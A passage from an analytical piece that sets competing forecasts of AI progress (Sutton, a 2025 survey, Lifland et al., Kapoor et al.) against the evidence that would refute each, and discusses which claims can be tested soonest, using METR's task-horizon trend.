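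| Sutton: a machine must keep learning from experience | An agent with fixed weights and a file of notes improves over a year in a job as much as a new employee does |
| Most respondents to the 2025 survey: scaling current approaches is unlikely to be enough | A general AI arrives through more computation and data, with no new method |
| Lifland and colleagues: AI researchers surpass the best humans in 2027 | 2027 ends without a deliberate slowdown, and AI companies still depend on their human researchers |
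| Kapoor and colleagues: AI is much weaker at open-ended work, and institutions set the pace | Expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, and organisations change as fast as the models do |

The survey's position is the hardest to test, because "current approaches" has no agreed meaning. A respondent in 2025 who saw reasoning models, which were new in late 2024, as part of the current approach would credit their later success to scaling, while one who saw them as a new idea would not. Sutton could likewise call an agent that rewrites its own notes a system that learns from experience. Forecasters need to specify which features of "present designs" must stay the same, such as fixed weights after release or training by gradient descent.

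The claims by Lifland et al. and Kapoor et al. are the easiest to check soon. If METR's trend continues, horizons will grow from 27 hours to around 270, or nearly seven working weeks, within a year. That alone would not settle the dispute, since both groups expect models to improve at checkable tasks. The repeated research test is more informative, because Lifland et al.'s forecast requires agents to pass it by about the end of 2027. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that he thinks his framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.
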